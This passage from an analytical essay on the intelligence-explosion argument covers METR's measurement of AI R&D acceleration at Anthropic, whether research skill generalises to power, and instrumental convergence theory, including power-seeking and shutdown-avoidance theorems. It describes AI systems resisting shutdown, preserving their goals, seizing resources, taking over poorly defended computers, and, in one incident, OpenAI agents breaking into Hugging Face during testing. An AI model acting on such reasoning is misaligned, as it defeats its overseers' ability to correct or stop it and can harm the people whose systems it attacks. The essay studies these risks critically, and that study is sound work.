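For efficiency, Tadepalli wants to know how quickly the compute needed to run an AI at a fixed level of performance falls. Gundlach and colleagues estimated this from the prices of models that anyone can download and run. After removing the effect of better hardware, they found that the cost of reaching a given score on a test of graduate-level science questions fell about 3.2-fold a year. This is the quantity Tadepalli wants, but the estimate covers few models and less than two years. He gives it half the weight and divides the rest equally among three estimates of training efficiency, including the very low one for gains that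 don't depend on scale.

By this estimate, efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year. Staff at the leading companies grow about 2.4-fold, so the efficiency returns are 1.07. This means each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, just above the required minimum of twice as efficient. The estimate is sensitive to small changes in method. Dropping the scale-independent estimate and sharing its weight between the other two training estimates raises the returns to about 1.2. Counting experimental compute as a research input, as Ho and Whitfill do in one version, lowers them to 0.8, below the threshold of 1.

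To measure AI's takeover of research tasks, Tadepalli uses the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task that an AI completes in half of its attempts, with length defined as the time a skilled person needs. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46 percent of the growth to software. He then estimates how research work is divided among tasks of different lengths, and concludes that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work people still do. These estimates give capability returns of 3.45.

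This margin is less secure than it looks because the 60 percent figure comes from a curve fitted to only 15 tasks longer than four hours, the longest of which took people 18.5 hours. Fitting the curve to all tasks longer than one hour lowers the capability returns to about 1.4. Nobody has measured how well AI's work on some research tasks can make up for a shortage of human work on others, so Tadepalli borrows a value from a model of the wider economy. If no such substitution is possible, the returns also drop to about 1.4. With both changes, they drop to about 0.5. METR's tasks also have automatic scoring and a clearly defined scope, unlike much real research.

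To combine these uncertainties, Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of values from plausible ranges:

| Result | Value |
|---|---|
| Capability returns, 95 percent interval | 0.60 to 8.22 |
| Efficiency returns, 95 percent interval | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Draws in which both exceed 1 | 49 percent |
| Draws in which only capability returns exceed 1 | 37 percent |
| Draws in which only efficiency returns exceed 1 | 7 percent |
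| Draws in which neither exceeds 1 | 7 percent |

He warns against reading 49 percent as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on ranges he chose to cover the published evidence. The more useful result is that learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty, while learning all five other inputs would remove 24 percent. An explosion occurs in none of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress and in 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth.

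### Why the two calculations differ

Both papers put the returns to research close to 1, but they differ on how much research effort grows as AI improves. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that today, while people still do much of the work, a 1 percent gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.56 percent to research effort. Tadepalli asks what would happen in the long run if automation kept advancing at its recent rate. When AI systems supply nearly all the research labour, a 1 percent gain in their efficiency adds 1 percent to research effort.

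The two results are therefore compatible. The loop could be too weak to sustain itself in 2026 and become strong enough after further automation. But this depends on automation not slowing before it is complete, and on compute for experiments, which Tadepalli leaves out but describes as one of the biggest potential bottlenecks.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, used changes in relative prices to estimate how easily AI companies can replace compute with research labour. When they counted all research compute, they got an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, meaning labour can readily make up for scarce compute. When they counted only experiments at the scale of the newest models, they got −0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero. With an elasticity of zero, labour and compute are useful only in fixed proportions, so extra researchers would achieve nothing without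 more compute.

Cunningham and colleagues call these findings inconclusive and suggest that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare the results. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answer matters a great deal because experiments use most of the compute. Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 OpenAI spent about 90 percent of its research compute on experiments rather than final training runs.

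### What the companies report

Anthropic has published an index of how much of its own AI research is automated. According to Chan and colleagues, AI systems did 26 percent of this work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent five months earlier. To build the index, Anthropic divided its model research into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each one. It released only the totals, so outsiders can't check the categories or the ratings.

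The index still offers a rough check on Tadepalli's capability returns. If it measured the share of tasks AI can do, the share left to people would have fallen from 99 to 74 percent in five months. With that change and his other values, Tadepalli's formula gives returns of about 1, far below 3.45. The true figure could be higher, because five months is a short period and AI may be able to do tasks that Anthropic hasn't yet handed over to it. But the result is another reason to doubt that the capability condition is safely met.

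OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days. Chan and colleagues, some of whom work for these companies, repeat both companies' claims without testing them.

Independent tests have been less favorable to AI, though they are narrower. In early 2025 METR had 16 experienced programmers work on 246 real tasks from their own projects, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. AI made them slower. The tools have improved enormously since, so the result is weak evidence about 2026, but no later trial has replaced it. METR repeated the experiment with 57 programmers but considers the data unreliable, partly because the participants were selective about which tasks they submitted.

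In another METR test, from July 2026, AI agents working alone tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Human contributors to this task spend roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1 percent improvement. The agents found their first improvements more cheaply than people did, but made hardly any further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. This suggests that AI quickly runs out of easy discoveries and then needs people for the rest. However, the test was a single run on one problem, and Anthropic's researchers work together with much more capable models.

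### METR's measurements inside Anthropic

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that greatly accelerates research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company reaches this threshold when it observes or expects two years' worth of normal progress in one year, and automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. METR reviewed the unredacted report and calculated that Anthropic's figures implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold.

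METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, it studied test results for released and unreleased models, data on compute and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It found that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Allowing for other uncertainties, METR's overall range is 1.3 to 3, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

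The estimate depends on which models and benchmarks you include. Lorica reports that it varies from 1.1 to 2.9 with the method of analysis and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are added. It also depends heavily on three unreleased models. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone would fit a single jump with Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, on which AI may be improving faster than on open-ended research.

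METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that its evaluators found most informative, so readers have to take much of this on trust. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster.

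On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic announced in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier it had said that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Zinner notes that Anthropic doesn't say in the filing which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them.

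### What a doubled pace implies

Doubling overall progress would require a much larger increase in research labour, as Cotra (2026) explains step by step in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence.

AI progress comes from both better software and more compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve about two to three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Software progress depends on labour and experiments, and if the two matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that figure, or four- to ninefold. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so Cotra puts the gain needed by now at roughly tenfold. Anthropic's staff reported a gain of about twelvefold when using its most capable internal model, double what they had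 reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5.

The agreement between the tenfold and twelvefold estimates is encouraging but weak evidence. The twelvefold figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and Cotra's assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, which Whitfill and Wu were unable to establish. If METR is right about the cause of the acceleration, though, the strictest version of the compute bottleneck looks doubtful. Extra AI labour could hardly have sped up progress this much if it were useless without a matching increase in experiments, unless it also reduced the compute each experiment needed.

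A twelvefold gain is also roughly what Cunningham and colleagues' calculation would have required over 16 ECI points. But Anthropic's internal models are more capable than Opus 4.8, so the gain is spread over more points. Over 20 points, for example, it would be about 12 percent a point, which is closer to the threshold than 9 percent but still below it. The most recent increase may be steeper. If fewer than about 4.5 points separate Mythos 5 from the newest internal model, a doubling of productivity between them would exceed 15 percent a point. These estimates assume that the staff's reports are accurate and that their productivity can be treated as research effort. Both assumptions probably make the loop look stronger than it is.

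Cotra warns that the acceleration could compound, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR saw no significant bottlenecks to further acceleration. But a doubled pace doesn't prove that the loop can sustain itself. Suppose the three numbers in Cunningham and colleagues' model multiply to 0.5. Each gain in capability then leads to another half as large, and 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... adds up to 2. Progress eventually reaches twice the pace that growing staff and hardware would produce alone, and stays there. Their September estimate of 0.56 would eventually give 2.3 times that pace, well within METR's range.

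A loop of this kind would approach its new pace gradually, so a doubling within a year could mean the loop is stronger than 0.56 or still getting stronger. The next few model generations should help distinguish these possibilities. A loop with a fixed strength below 1 would settle at a steady pace, while one whose strength had passed 1 would keep accelerating even if Anthropic stopped adding staff and chips.

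## From better AI research to general superiority over people

METR's measurements at Anthropic concern AI research, and an AI that speeds up that research might still be poor at running a company or planning a war. The argument therefore needs the breadth premise (P3), which many versions leave out. P3 combines three claims: skill at AI research brings skill at other things, ability can rise far above the human level, and greater ability brings greater power over the world.

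### Skills that come with AI research

Most of the capacities people care about, such as making weapons or taking over the world, don't amplify themselves. In Chalmers's version of the argument, such a capacity explodes only if it correlates with one that does amplify itself. Many mental abilities correlate in people, but Chalmers warns that these correlations may not hold in machines.

The correlation he requires is weak. For any level of H, there has to be some level of G high enough to produce it, but there is no limit on how long reaching that level can take. Suppose G grows by 10 percent a generation. A hundredfold rise in H takes 49 generations if H rises in proportion to G, and 73 if it needs a thousandfold rise in G. But if H gains only one point each time G rises tenfold, a gain of 100 points takes about 2,400 generations, and G may stop growing long before then.

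Chalmers adds that even if skill at designing AI doesn't make a machine a good strategist, it may enable the machine to build one. Similarly, a brilliant designer needn't be happy, but might be able to create happy systems. He suspects that enough capacities will correlate with design skill in one of these ways to make an explosion interesting, though he calls the extent of the correlation an open question.

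An AI that excels at AI research could build a superb strategist only if it had a way to train one. A program's speed can be measured thousands of times a day, but wars and elections are rare and their results are hard to interpret, so the AI might not have enough data to train a system in strategy.

### When only narrow capabilities accelerate

Cunningham and colleagues build this possibility into their model by dividing AI capability into narrow capability, which finds better algorithms, and broad capability, which produces economic output. Only narrow capability feeds back into AI research, so the self-improvement loop can accelerate without any contribution from broad capability.

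Let e be the percentage by which broad capability rises when algorithms become 1 percent more efficient, and let s be the percentage by which e itself changes. If p is the growth exponent for algorithmic efficiency, broad capability accelerates only if

p + s > 1.

Suppose p is 1.2, so that algorithmic progress accelerates, and e falls by a quarter each time efficiency doubles. Then s is about −0.42, and the sum is below 1. After ten doublings, efficiency is improving four times as fast in percentage terms as at the start, but broad capability is improving less than a quarter as fast. Someone who looked only at AI research would see an explosion and miss the slowdown in the rest of the economy.

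Cunningham and colleagues suggest that this could happen if scaling up is enough for AI to surpass people at improving algorithms, but a shortage of data holds it back elsewhere. They think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term, mainly in tasks whose results are easy to check, including software, games and mathematics. AI might solve long-standing mathematical puzzles and help chemists find new materials while progress in messier fields remained slow.

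They admit the division is too clean. A narrow system trying to raise its benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples, which would help in the fields where data are scarce. The chance of such a discovery is hard to estimate, and making it may require the kind of research taste that narrow systems lack.

Some narrow capabilities would also give an AI considerable power. Breaking into a computer has a fairly clear test of success, and computers control money, communications and the hardware that AI runs on. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't need to be good at politics or business. An AI that was superhuman only at such tasks would fall far short of Good's machine, but it could still be very dangerous.

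### Room above human ability

Yudkowsky argued in more detail than Chalmers that there is room for ability above the human level, in his 2008 debate with Hanson, published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He noted that neurons run at less than a millionth of the speed of transistors, and that human thinking has many visible flaws. He said scientists spend most of their time chasing false leads, clinging to bad ideas or not working at all, and estimated that correcting these faults would speed up the intellectual part of science at least a thousandfold.

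Hanson replied that seeing a flaw is different from knowing how to fix it. You can tell that a car's bumper is too heavy without knowing how to make a car. Human flaws show that better minds are possible, but the improvements may still be hard to find. The comparison with transistors is also loose, because reproducing a single step of human thought might take an enormous number of transistor operations.

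Some tasks leave more room for improvement than others. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a program that runs at 50 percent of the maximum possible efficiency and so can improve only twofold. Even the most intelligent machine imaginable can't do better than draw at noughts and crosses against a careful child. We can't tell from a general claim about the limits of intelligence whether strategy or persuasion is more like noughts and crosses or chess, at which machines have far surpassed people.

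Machines could also surpass people through numbers and speed. If Chan and colleagues are right that one company could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, those systems could outperform any human team at many tasks, even if none were more intelligent than the best person. This makes it easier to defend the claim that there is room above human ability, but it doesn't support the much greater leap to Chalmers's AI++.

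### Could one project pull far ahead?

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that machines would eventually do most of the world's thinking, but disagreed about whether a single AI could start out unimportant and quickly become powerful enough to take over the world. Hanson considered this unlikely, though he was glad that someone was working on it.

Hanson asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company that uses its tools to improve its tools, keeps the improvements to itself, and eventually produces so cheaply that it can dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers this way. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, decades before most people had them. But the team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early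 1970s. He concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Hanson also argued that first movers have become less dominant over time. Early humans displaced their rivals almost completely. About half of the spread of farming came from farmers taking over land, and the other half from their neighbours copying them. Industry gave northern Europe a large advantage, but its regions depended on one another, and other countries could copy them. He attributed the change mainly to information leaking more easily.

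Yudkowsky thought the rise of humans was the better comparison. Engelbart's tools did not improve his brain, while an AI could improve the system that makes the improvements. He also doubted that AI projects could share much. Two AIs with different designs that learn about apples will store the knowledge in incompatible forms, so it may be easier for each to learn from scratch. In this respect AI projects resembled species, whose members share genes only with each other. Hanson answered that such incompatibility was typical of visionaries' work, and that commercial developers try much harder to follow common standards.

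Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about this because they had different views of what makes a mind powerful. Yudkowsky emphasised its architecture. He argued that chimpanzees have brains very similar to ours and know some things we don't, such as how to fish for ants with a branch, but no amount of such knowledge makes them competitive in science. Hanson thought the content of a mind, meaning everything it has learned, mattered more. He compared a new AI to a new city in the desert. Even with a better street plan than New York's, the city would attract few people, because New York already has so much in it.

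Language models fit neither view well. They acquired their abilities from a huge amount of human writing, as Hanson's emphasis on content would suggest. But developers trained them largely by feeding raw text to a general learning algorithm, and Hanson had called it "pure fantasy" that such a method could produce human-level intelligence. Yudkowsky had expected that a well-designed mind would need little data and only local resources. But the leading projects now need vast data centres, which makes a takeover from an obscure basement much less plausible than it seemed in 2008.

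A large company could still pull far ahead. Suppose a rival takes six months to copy the leader. At the normal pace, the leader is half a year of progress ahead. If both advance ten times as fast but copying still takes six months, the gap grows to five years of normal progress. Cunningham and colleagues therefore worry that a small difference in technical skill could become a large difference in power. Copying might get faster too, since the rival also has AI researchers, but companies can try to prevent leaks, as Anthropic did with its redactions to METR's report.

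If Hanson is right that gains spread, this most clearly undermines the scenario in which one AI takes over. The conclusion of the explosion argument could still hold, because many AI systems with different owners could still far surpass people. Competitors would keep each owner in check, but that helps people only if some of the competitors remain under human control.

### Limits on turning ability into power

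In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei proposes a useful concept for thinking about these limits, the marginal returns to intelligence. Economists ask how much an extra worker adds when the number of machines stays the same, and Amodei asks how much extra intelligence adds when other resources stay the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing from more pilots, and a more intelligent AI likewise gains little when something else it needs is scarce.

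Amodei lists several scarce or fixed things that could limit AI. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, so experiments take time. Some fields lack data, as particle physics does when theorists have to wait for a new accelerator. Some systems are too chaotic to predict, however intelligent the forecaster. Human laws and habits slow change, and physical laws set absolute limits. Amodei expects these limits to hold AI back at first and then matter less as AI finds ways around them. He predicts that powerful AI could still compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10.

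A simple example shows how both halves of his view can be right. Suppose a drug takes three years to design and seven to test on patients. Even if AI reduces the design time to nothing, the first new drug still takes seven years. But if nine out of ten drugs fail their tests, an AI that could identify the failures in advance would get ten times as many successful drugs from the same number of trials. However, the AI would need good data on how drugs act in people, and that data may have to come from trials.

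The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect the limits to hold for much longer. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. They distinguish between inventing new methods, developing useful products, and spreading those products through society. In slides on the essay, Narayanan describes limits on speed at every stage, including unreliable products, the time people take to learn to use them, safety requirements, and the need to change organisations and laws. He and Kapoor also warn that exams and benchmarks measure progress in methods and are poor predictors of economic usefulness.

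Their most important point for P3 is that capability differs from power, which also depends on what people let an AI do and what it can get hold of. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, their companion to the essay, they add that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so improving itself won't remove them. They conclude that people should worry less about how fast capabilities develop and concentrate on deployment, because that is when AI's benefits and risks appear.

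The Hugging Face attack is a problem for this conclusion because it happened while OpenAI was testing its agents, before any customer had adopted them. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that giving agents access to live computers is already a form of deployment, and that better controls at that stage would have prevented the attack. But deployment would then start inside the laboratory, where none of the slow processes of public adoption apply. Those processes don't apply to AI research either, because a company can use AI to build AI without anyone else's permission.

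*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, disputes both that advanced AI will spread slowly and that its progress is strictly limited in speed. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply from 2026, criticises Narayanan and Kapoor's measures of adoption. It also raises the possibility that AI will change society slowly but still be unlike any earlier technology. That would fit Chalmers's loose timescale, but not an explosion that compresses years of progress into months.

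In *AI as Social Technology*, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2026) criticise forecasters who expect advanced AI to simply dissolve human institutions. This is a fair complaint against anyone who assumes that courts, companies and governments will stop mattering once machines are intelligent enough. It is less effective against the worry that an AI, or the people who own one, might gain power through those institutions.

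How much these limits protect people depends on what the AI is trying to do. Raising economic output requires the cooperation of millions of firms and workers, but an AI could steal money or computing power wherever security is weak. Yudkowsky pointed out in the debate that an AI could take over the internet's poorly defended computers and then defend them against other AIs. It would be much harder for an AI to replace people altogether than to harm them, because replacing them would require power stations, chip factories and machines to maintain them.

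### Signs of spread in 2026

The evidence Cunningham and colleagues collect shows large gains in work close to AI research. Anthropic compared Claude's choices of the next research step with those of its human researchers. Models from 2025 made the better choice about half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026. Lines of code added per engineer per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, although more code doesn't necessarily mean more useful software.

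Progress is uneven even within this work. Recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, but still usually fail at complex debugging. Reported gains are also smaller outside the leading companies. Technical workers in a METR survey published in May 2026 estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, whereas Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold gain.

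AI's effects are much less visible in the wider economy. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine out of ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years. Physical expansion has also met resistance, and local opposition in the United States led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

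These figures probably understate AI's usefulness. For most of the three years the survey covers, firms had much weaker models than they have now. Some of the benefit also goes to people who use chatbots for free or for a small fee. When Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked people how much they would accept to give up chatbots, the total value was substantially more than the chatbot companies' revenue. Still, nothing in the wider economy resembles the doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic.

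There are two explanations for this gap. AI may already have broad abilities that firms are slow to use, as Narayanan and Kapoor's account of adoption would suggest. In that case, an AI or its owner could use those abilities without waiting for everyone else. Or AI may be good mainly at tasks whose results are easy to check, in which case it still lacks most of the abilities P3 requires. Evidence from firms that have already reorganised their work around AI could help decide between these explanations. If these firms make large gains in messy work such as management and negotiation, slow adoption is the main obstacle. If even they gain little outside software, the breadth premise is less plausible than the progress of AI research would suggest.

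## Why systems with different goals might seek the same means

Instrumental convergence (P4) is the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means. It is the main reason to doubt that a machine that far surpassed people would leave them alone.

### Five means to most ends

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, introduced the argument with a robot built only to play chess. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), a transcript of his presentation on the paper, he predicts that without very careful design, the robot would resist shutdown, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. He calls such tendencies drives, meaning that they appear "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, avoids the word because it suggests an urge. People file tax returns to stay out of trouble, but nobody would say they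 have a drive to do it. Bostrom lists five means that most agents would have a reason to seek, though each reason has its limits.

The first is self-preservation. An agent whose goal extends into the future can usually do more for that goal if it continues to exist. The chess robot doesn't need to fear death to recognize that it can't play chess once it is switched off. An agent loses this reason to survive if it can finish its task before the shutdown, or if something else would pursue the goal equally well. Bostrom notes that software can copy itself, so an AI might care little about the survival of any particular copy.

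By similar reasoning, an agent has a reason to preserve its goals. A robot that wants to play chess expects to play less of it if someone makes it want to play checkers too, so it has a reason to prevent the change. But an agent might adopt a new goal to win others' trust, for example by coming to value keeping its promises for its own sake. It might also drop part of a complicated goal that takes up more storage than it is worth. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that a very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* denies that instrumental rationality requires agents to preserve their goals at all.

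Better cognition helps with almost everything an agent does later. Omohundro doubts that developers could prevent self-improvement with technical barriers, because an intelligent system would treat a barrier as a problem to solve. However, thinking uses resources, and an agent with reliable expert advice may not need to be clever. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

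A less obvious objection, which Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, attribute to Peter Salib, is that an AI may be unable to control the goals of its improved successor and may therefore see self-improvement as a risk. If Salib is right, an AI with its own goals could have a reason to stay out of the accelerating loop (P2), although an AI that simply does the research its developers assign would have no such reason.

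With better technology, an agent can get more of what it wants from the same inputs. Whether the technology is worth developing depends on the resources required and on who benefits. Bostrom points out that the Luddite weavers had good reasons to oppose mechanical looms, which made cloth cheaper but made their skills worthless. He thinks the case for perfecting technology is clearest for a superintelligent agent without serious rivals.

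Finally, matter, energy, space and time are useful for nearly any goal. Bostrom argues that even an agent with a modest goal might keep acquiring them. An AI told to make 32 paperclips could use further resources to check its count, then check again, with smaller and smaller benefits but no reason to stop. This argument holds only if the agent has nothing better to do and gives up almost nothing to get the resources. An agent may do better to leave resources alone if they are hard for it to gather and use, or if rivals already hold them.

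### From useful means to catastrophe

Bostrom defines instrumental convergence in a single sentence that starts with what would help an agent and ends with what the agent is likely to do. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, separates these and adds a stronger claim:

- Usefulness: certain means would help to achieve a wide range of final goals.
- Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those means.
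- Catastrophic pursuit: they would pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

An agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, says that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he values his time more than the money, so he isn't trying to become one. He also imagines an AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Advanced technology and a hoard of resources might be useful to it, but acquiring them would delay the milk.

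An AI that pursues resources also won't necessarily do so in ways that are catastrophic for humanity. Thorstad wants money and works for it, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI that needs more computing power might likewise rent it. The argument for catastrophe has to show that an AI would pursue resources in catastrophic ways, because one that buys what it needs, or gives up when someone refuses, is no threat to humanity.

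One common reply is that a superintelligence could acquire power with such small drawbacks that it would have no reason to hold back. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes the drawbacks are small is assuming something about the agent's desires. This is only partly right, because a more capable agent needs less time and is less likely to fail, and those advantages matter whatever it wants. But if the agent minds hurting people, greater ability doesn't make it any easier to take power without hurting them.

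In Bostrom's example, an AI that wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible would cooperate with people for as long as that produced the most digits, and turn on them once it expected more digits from destroying them. This leads to catastrophe only if the AI has the opportunity, its goal has no natural stopping point, and it has no concern for people that outweighs the extra digits. The last two conditions are facts about its final goal. So the version of P4 strong enough to support the conclusion of catastrophe already relies on part of the premise of unsuitable goals (P5).

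### A theorem about shutdown

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to replace examples such as the chess robot with mathematics. To see the main idea, suppose an agent has two actions. One leads to shutdown, and the other lets it choose between three outcomes, A, B and C. The agent stays in whichever outcome it chooses, and it cares only about where it ends up.

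Now draw a reward for each of the four end states, including shutdown, independently from the same continuous distribution. Each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutdown is the best choice one time in four. The best policy avoids shutdown the other three times. If the second action leaves n outcomes open, the probability that the best policy avoids shutdown is

n/(n + 1),

which is 90 percent for nine outcomes and 99 percent for ninety-nine.

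The agent usually avoids shutdown only because staying on lets it reach more states. Shutdown itself gets the same reward on average as A, B or C. This tendency also depends on the agent looking far enough ahead. If staying on leads first to a waiting state, and the agent considers only the reward of its very next state, it compares one state with one other, and each action is best half the time.

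Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by the best reward an agent can get from a given state, averaged over many possible reward functions. If rewards are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the shutdown state is worth 1/2 on average, while choosing the best of A, B and C is worth 3/4, so the action that avoids shutdown also gains power.

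Their general theorem doesn't require random rewards. Any four different numbers, such as 10, 5, 2 and 0, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest number in 6 of them, and another outcome gets it in 18. When Turner and colleagues write that "most" reward functions favour keeping options open, they mean most rearrangements of any given reward function. Apart from ties, the theorem guarantees at least half. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, being caught by a ghost ends the game at once, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible endings. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghost, even though few resemble the game's real scoring.

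The theorem counts every rearrangement equally, but developers don't choose goals that way. If they built ten systems and gave nine of them the highest reward for shutting down, the best policy for those nine would be to shut down, however many other outcomes that ruled out. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but warn that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

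They also limit their results to agents that follow the best possible policy in a finite, fully observable environment. Even then, most goals in some cases don't favour the more powerful position. In one of their examples, the route to greater power is best for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions, because it is a detour for the rest. They say that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI would seek power.

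*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumptions that the agent acts optimally and sees everything. It requires only that the agent's decision-making be retargetable, meaning that changing its settings can redirect it from the smaller set of outcomes to the larger. If each setting that leads to the smaller set has n rearrangements that lead to the larger, and these never overlap, then settings that lead to the larger set are at least n times as common. In the shutdown case, you can swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for A, B or C, so the ratio is at least three to one.

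Many decision rules are retargetable, including one that picks an outcome at random. A rule that always chooses shutdown is not, because changing its settings has no effect on what it chooses. Turner and Tadepalli also apply the idea to training. Developers want methods that can produce agents for many different tasks, depending on what the developers reward, and methods that flexible are probably retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that as training methods improve, this flexibility will lead to agents that seek power.

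The 2022 result covers far more systems, but it still counts possible settings regardless of which ones developers are likely to use. *The Veto Variable* (2026) similarly points out that the theorems describe tendencies across a space of goals, not facts about any particular agent. It also describes a 2023 paper by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár that is closer to practice. They consider only goals that fit an agent's training, and argue that an agent with such a goal is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their argument does not establish what today's systems have learned. Turner himself has argued that reward shapes a system during training without necessarily becoming what the system pursues.

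### Objections and replies

Gallow tests P4 with standard decision theory. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are sampled at random from all possible desires, and asks which acts would be rational for her. If two acts have different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour each. If those acts are her only options, her desires are equally likely to favour either. He finds no general bias towards survival, better cognition, technology or resources.

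He does find three weaker biases. Sia would tend to preserve her desires, to leave less to chance, and to choose acts that give her more choices later. The bias against chance is the least intuitive. Suppose two acts have certain outcomes, a third is a coin toss between two other outcomes, and the strength of her desire for each outcome follows a bell curve. She would choose the coin toss only about 30 percent of the time, and each of the others about 35 percent, because the coin toss is worth the average of two outcomes, and an average is less likely to be the highest of the three values.

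The bias towards more choices also produces the three-in-four result, so Gallow's findings don't contradict the theorem. He warns that having more choices is different from surviving or gaining power, though they may coincide in a particular decision. He adds in replies to commenters that acts that open up more choices can also leave more to chance, and that he doesn't know which bias would be stronger. Shutdown is an unusually clear case because an agent that is off has no choices. The effect of acquiring more land or money is less clear.

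The obvious weakness of Gallow's argument is that it assumes random desires. Bales and colleagues reply that the goals that matter are the ones future systems actually have. Gallow's model also treats desires for different outcomes as independent, so knowing how much Sia likes a world with a million paperclips doesn't help you predict how much she would like a world with a million and one. Real desires are rarely independent in this way. An agent that prefers a million paperclips to a thousand will probably prefer a billion to a million, and resources help with any goal of this kind.

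Gallow asks critics of his assumption to say what probabilities they would use instead. Those probabilities depend on how developers train their systems and what the systems learn, so critics can't derive them from decision theory. The theorems of Turner and colleagues also don't establish which goals are likely. If random goals are the wrong model, Gallow's negative results are much less convincing, but so is the claim that most goals favour avoiding shutdown.

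Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises a more basic difficulty. Bostrom's argument depends on an account of when a means promotes a goal. On one kind of account, a means promotes a goal if it raises the probability of achieving it, and on another, if it fits the goal in some way. Sharadin argues that neither supports the dangerous form of instrumental convergence. A defender of P4 could answer that the argument doesn't need the notion of promotion, since an agent can simply compare the expected value of its options. That reply works for agents that resemble the ones in decision theory, but whether advanced AI systems will resemble them is an open question.

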